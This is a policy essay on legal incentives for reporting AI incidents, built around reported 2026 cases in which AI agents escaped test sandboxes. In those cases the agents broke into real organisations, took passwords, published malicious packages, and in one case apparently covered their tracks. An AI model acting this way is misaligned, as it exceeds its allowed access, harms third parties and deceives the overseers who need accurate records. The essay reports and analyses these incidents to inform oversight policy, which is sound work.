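On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs, there were three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

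In one incident, Claude took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Anthropic then found a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Anthropic's later assessment, its first search had relied on an AI agent and overlooked some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found no other incidents as serious. A duty to report every sign of internet access would therefore have sent a regulator millions of harmless cases, while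 a duty to report unauthorised entry would have produced a handful of reports.

More incidents came to light in the autumn. Curi and colleagues report that the Anthropic agent that filled in visa forms had submitted 20 applications, and that the State Department processed none of them. OpenAI had found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents the government tabled in parliament.

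| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Anthropic, first three break-ins | April onwards | July 24 | July 27, for those it could reach |
| Anthropic, visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the Medicare breach. The company apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, but it did know for at least 29. Australia's prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have required a report by about August 15, and a 15-day deadline by August 27. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look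 for breaches sooner.

It also matters who receives the report. OpenAI wrote to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. A single government contact for AI incidents would probably have saved a week without burdening the developer.

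California's SB 53 would probably not have required reports of most of these incidents, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category might cover the Hugging Face break-in, since NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks. But OpenAI could dispute whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kahn reports that Anthropic described the agent responsible for the visa applications as a "non-frontier research agent". If that means its model was below the threshold, the law would not have applied to that incident.

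### Was disclosure punished?

Disclosure brought both companies trouble. Anthropic faced the questions a plaintiff would ask to prove carelessness. Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked the company to release its logs and to say whether it had learned of the break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted a review. In a follow-up letter, the office asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for checking the test environments' network logs, and complained that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone noticed unusual activity before July 23.

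Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September, OpenAI also faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa's includes a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents.

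The states would very likely have sued anyway. Their main claims are that OpenAI misled the public about safety and collected children's data without proper consent, much like the claims Meta had just settled. All eight complaints target OpenAI, although Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins. The admissions gave the states more evidence and perhaps one extra claim in Iowa.

The European inquiries depend more directly on the disclosures. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office began looking into both companies in October and that lawyers immediately contested its power to do so. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin in December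 or January, but the Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Anthropic's candour may also weaken its position if it is sued. In July it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model. After a longer analysis, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and attributed the break-ins partly to "recklessness" in its models. A plaintiff's lawyer would much prefer the second account, although a reckless model does not prove that the company was reckless. A firm that expected a lawsuit could have chosen not to revise the July account.

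Whether silence would have been worse for the companies depends on the chance of exposure. Anthropic's victims had not detected the break-ins, so the chance may have been low for any single incident. But outside researchers have since linked further incidents to OpenAI's agents, according to Merken and Scarcella, and many employees at each company must have known about the reviews. If a company hid ten incidents and each had a 5% chance of coming out, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. The company would then have to explain the others too. If it had also advertised its safety while hiding them, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the concealment as deception.

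OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, which revealed break-ins at three organisations. This was a clear benefit of disclosure, but neither company could profit from it. A company that weighs only its own legal costs will therefore disclose less than would be best for everyone.

### What a protection protects

Governments can encourage reporting by protecting those who report incidents. A law can spare them a penalty, stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, or block the victim's claim.

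Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer discovers its agent has destroyed other companies' records, costing them $10 million. If this comes out, the developer must compensate them and pay a $1 million fine, the most California allows per violation. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out.

| What the developer does | Its expected cost ($m) | What victims can expect ($m) |
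|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2.2 | 2 |
| Reports, without protection | 11 | 10 |
| Reports, and plaintiffs cannot use the report, which halves their chance of winning | 6 | 5 |
| Reports, and pays no fine | 10 | 10 |
| Reports, and victims cannot sue | 1 | 0 |

The developer reports only if victims lose their claims, which leaves victims with less than if it had kept quiet. Waiving the fine barely helps because the fine is so small compared with the damages. A much larger fine for concealment, above $40 million and with nothing extra to pay for reporting, would make reporting cheaper while still letting victims recover everything. But a larger fine, like larger damages, also makes it worth spending more on concealment.

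American law already bars some reports from being used as evidence. Plaintiffs in a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air crash, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let a developer write frankly about what went wrong while leaving the agent's logs available to victims. In the table, protecting reports halves the money victims receive only because they have no other good evidence.

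### Aviation's reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report near misses, but few trusted it because the agency could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, and puts many of the reports in a public database.

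A pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by showing that he filed a report within ten days, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The protection for pilots who report incidents covers near misses but stops once someone is badly hurt. It does not affect a passenger's right to sue, which is one reason it has lasted so long with little opposition from victims. It also works because pilots usually fear losing their licences more than being sued, whereas AI developers have more to fear from lawsuits.

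ASRS has another limit that would matter for AI. It is good at revealing hazards, as the United crew's report would have done, but NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how often something happens, because pilots choose whether to report. If reports of an error double, pilots may be making it more often, or they may be more likely to report it because they have just read about it.

### Environmental audits

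Environmental audit laws are closer to the problem facing AI developers, because the reporter is a company. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 American states passed laws to encourage firms to check their own compliance with pollution rules. Some created an *audit privilege*, which keeps the audit report out of evidence, some granted *immunity* from penalties for violations that a firm found, disclosed and corrected, and many did both.

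The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges and offered reduced penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy of 1995, as later amended, a firm that reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it can avoid 75% of the punitive part of the fine, or all of it if a systematic audit found the violation. The firm must still give up any significant profit it made by breaking the rules. As with ASRS, a violation that caused serious actual harm does not qualify.

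The EPA cited a 1995 survey by the accountancy firm Price Waterhouse that found little support for the version of the ignorance argument used to defend the privilege. Over 90% of the companies that audited said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. The few large and medium-sized firms that did not audit generally saw no need to, and confidentiality was among their least important reasons. Companies may not admit in a survey that they are avoiding evidence, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection influenced them more than the wish for secrecy.

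In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) similarly found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Immunity therefore seems to increase reporting, but not to replace the need for enforcement.

The extra reports may not have concerned anything important. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms disclosed under the EPA's policy with those that the agency found itself. Firms mostly disclosed minor problems, such as missing paperwork, and less often illegal emissions. One would expect this if companies weigh the penalties they avoid by disclosing against the lawsuits they might invite, because neighbours rarely sue over paperwork.

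Evidence on whether these protections improve safety is mixed. Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities which disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits had no significant long-term effect on Michigan factories' compliance with hazardous waste rules. Firms that volunteer to disclose violations or conduct audits may already differ from those that do not, so neither study settles whether the protection prevented any pollution.

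AI developers would probably respond similarly. A safe harbour for reporters could bring in many reports of agents that briefly left a test environment but few of users who became dependent on a chatbot. Regular log inspections would bring out more of the second kind, because developers would know that someone else might find the pattern first.

### Safe harbours and anonymous databases for AI

Dean Ball's proposed safe harbour would protect the firm from the claim itself. In the version he published in 2025, government-licensed private bodies would audit developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

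Ball's plan rewards a developer for good procedures before an accident, which could prevent some harm, but not for honesty afterwards. Once the developer has its certificate, it gains nothing legally by telling anyone that a criminal has used its model, and the criminal's victim may have nobody else worth suing. The plan would make harms considerably more legible if the protection lapsed whenever a developer failed to report an incident on time. The auditor would need to inspect incident records as well as written policies.

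Anonymous databases protect whoever reports an incident without affecting the victim's legal claim. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched one in 2024 that lets companies share incidents involving AI systems without being named. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mostly on news stories, so they contain little that companies have kept to themselves.

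Anonymity is harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a handful of companies could have had an experimental agent break into a government server. If NASA's method removed every detail that identified the company, hardly any technical information would be left. The server's owner also wouldn't learn of the break-in from an anonymous report. A workable database would have to keep the company's name from the public, and the company would still have to notify the victim.

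### Paying the victims from a fund

The main objection to immunity is that injured people lose compensation so that everyone else can learn about AI accidents. It seems unfair that the supplier whose records an agent destroyed should have to give up a $10 million claim.

A *no-fault fund* can separate payment from blame. Since 1988 the United States has had one for vaccines, and it has paid out more than $5 billion. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. People with an injury on an official list do not have to prove causation if their symptoms began within a set time. In return, they must go to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and Congress has barred most claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

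In the invented example, a fund could pay victims the full $10 million and charge the developer that reported the incident up to $2.2 million without making silence more attractive. The developer would have the same incentive to prevent harm as if it had planned to stay silent, but victims would be much better off. But other developers would have to cover the remaining $7.8 million, so careful companies would subsidise careless ones. A fund with a flat tax, like the one for vaccines, would remove even the $2.2 million incentive.

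A fund would work best for harms that are easy to recognise, such as a wiped database. The vaccine injury list exists because researchers had studied which injuries vaccines can cause. A similar list for companion chatbots would require long-term studies that developers have little reason to do. Claims to the fund could also provide useful data, since people would have a reason to report injuries too small or uncertain for a lawsuit.

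### Employees who report

Protection for firms does not help if their leaders decide to stay silent. SB 53 therefore forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

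If an employee shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the law requires the developer to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a chatbot was harming lonely users would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected law-breaking. If nobody has broken a rule, she may have no protection, even if the harm is real.

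The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 would protect a wider group than California law does, including contractors.

OpenAI's dismissal of three people who worked on safety shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge these cases. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the dismissals became public on October 1.

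| Person | Their account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company gave her access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it |
| Balesni | He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests |

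OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the specific violations. The three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. In a joint letter on October 8, they wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak and could become a reason to give outside auditors less access.

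The timing fits either account. Korbak lost his job about a month after METR published its report on Hugging Face, so the dismissal could not have stopped that report, but it could discourage others from working with auditors. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who misuses an executive's email, even if that person works on safety. The written policies, the messages to METR, and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who shared similar material would be better evidence than either side's statements.

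Even if Korbak's account is right, SB 53 might not protect him. It covers warnings to public authorities and to certain colleagues, and METR is neither. This gap matters more as AI companies rely more on outside investigators, because an auditor can report only what employees feel safe telling it. Anthropic's agreement with METR expressly permits its employees to share confidential information. A law could give staff at every developer the same permission, whether or not the company consents.
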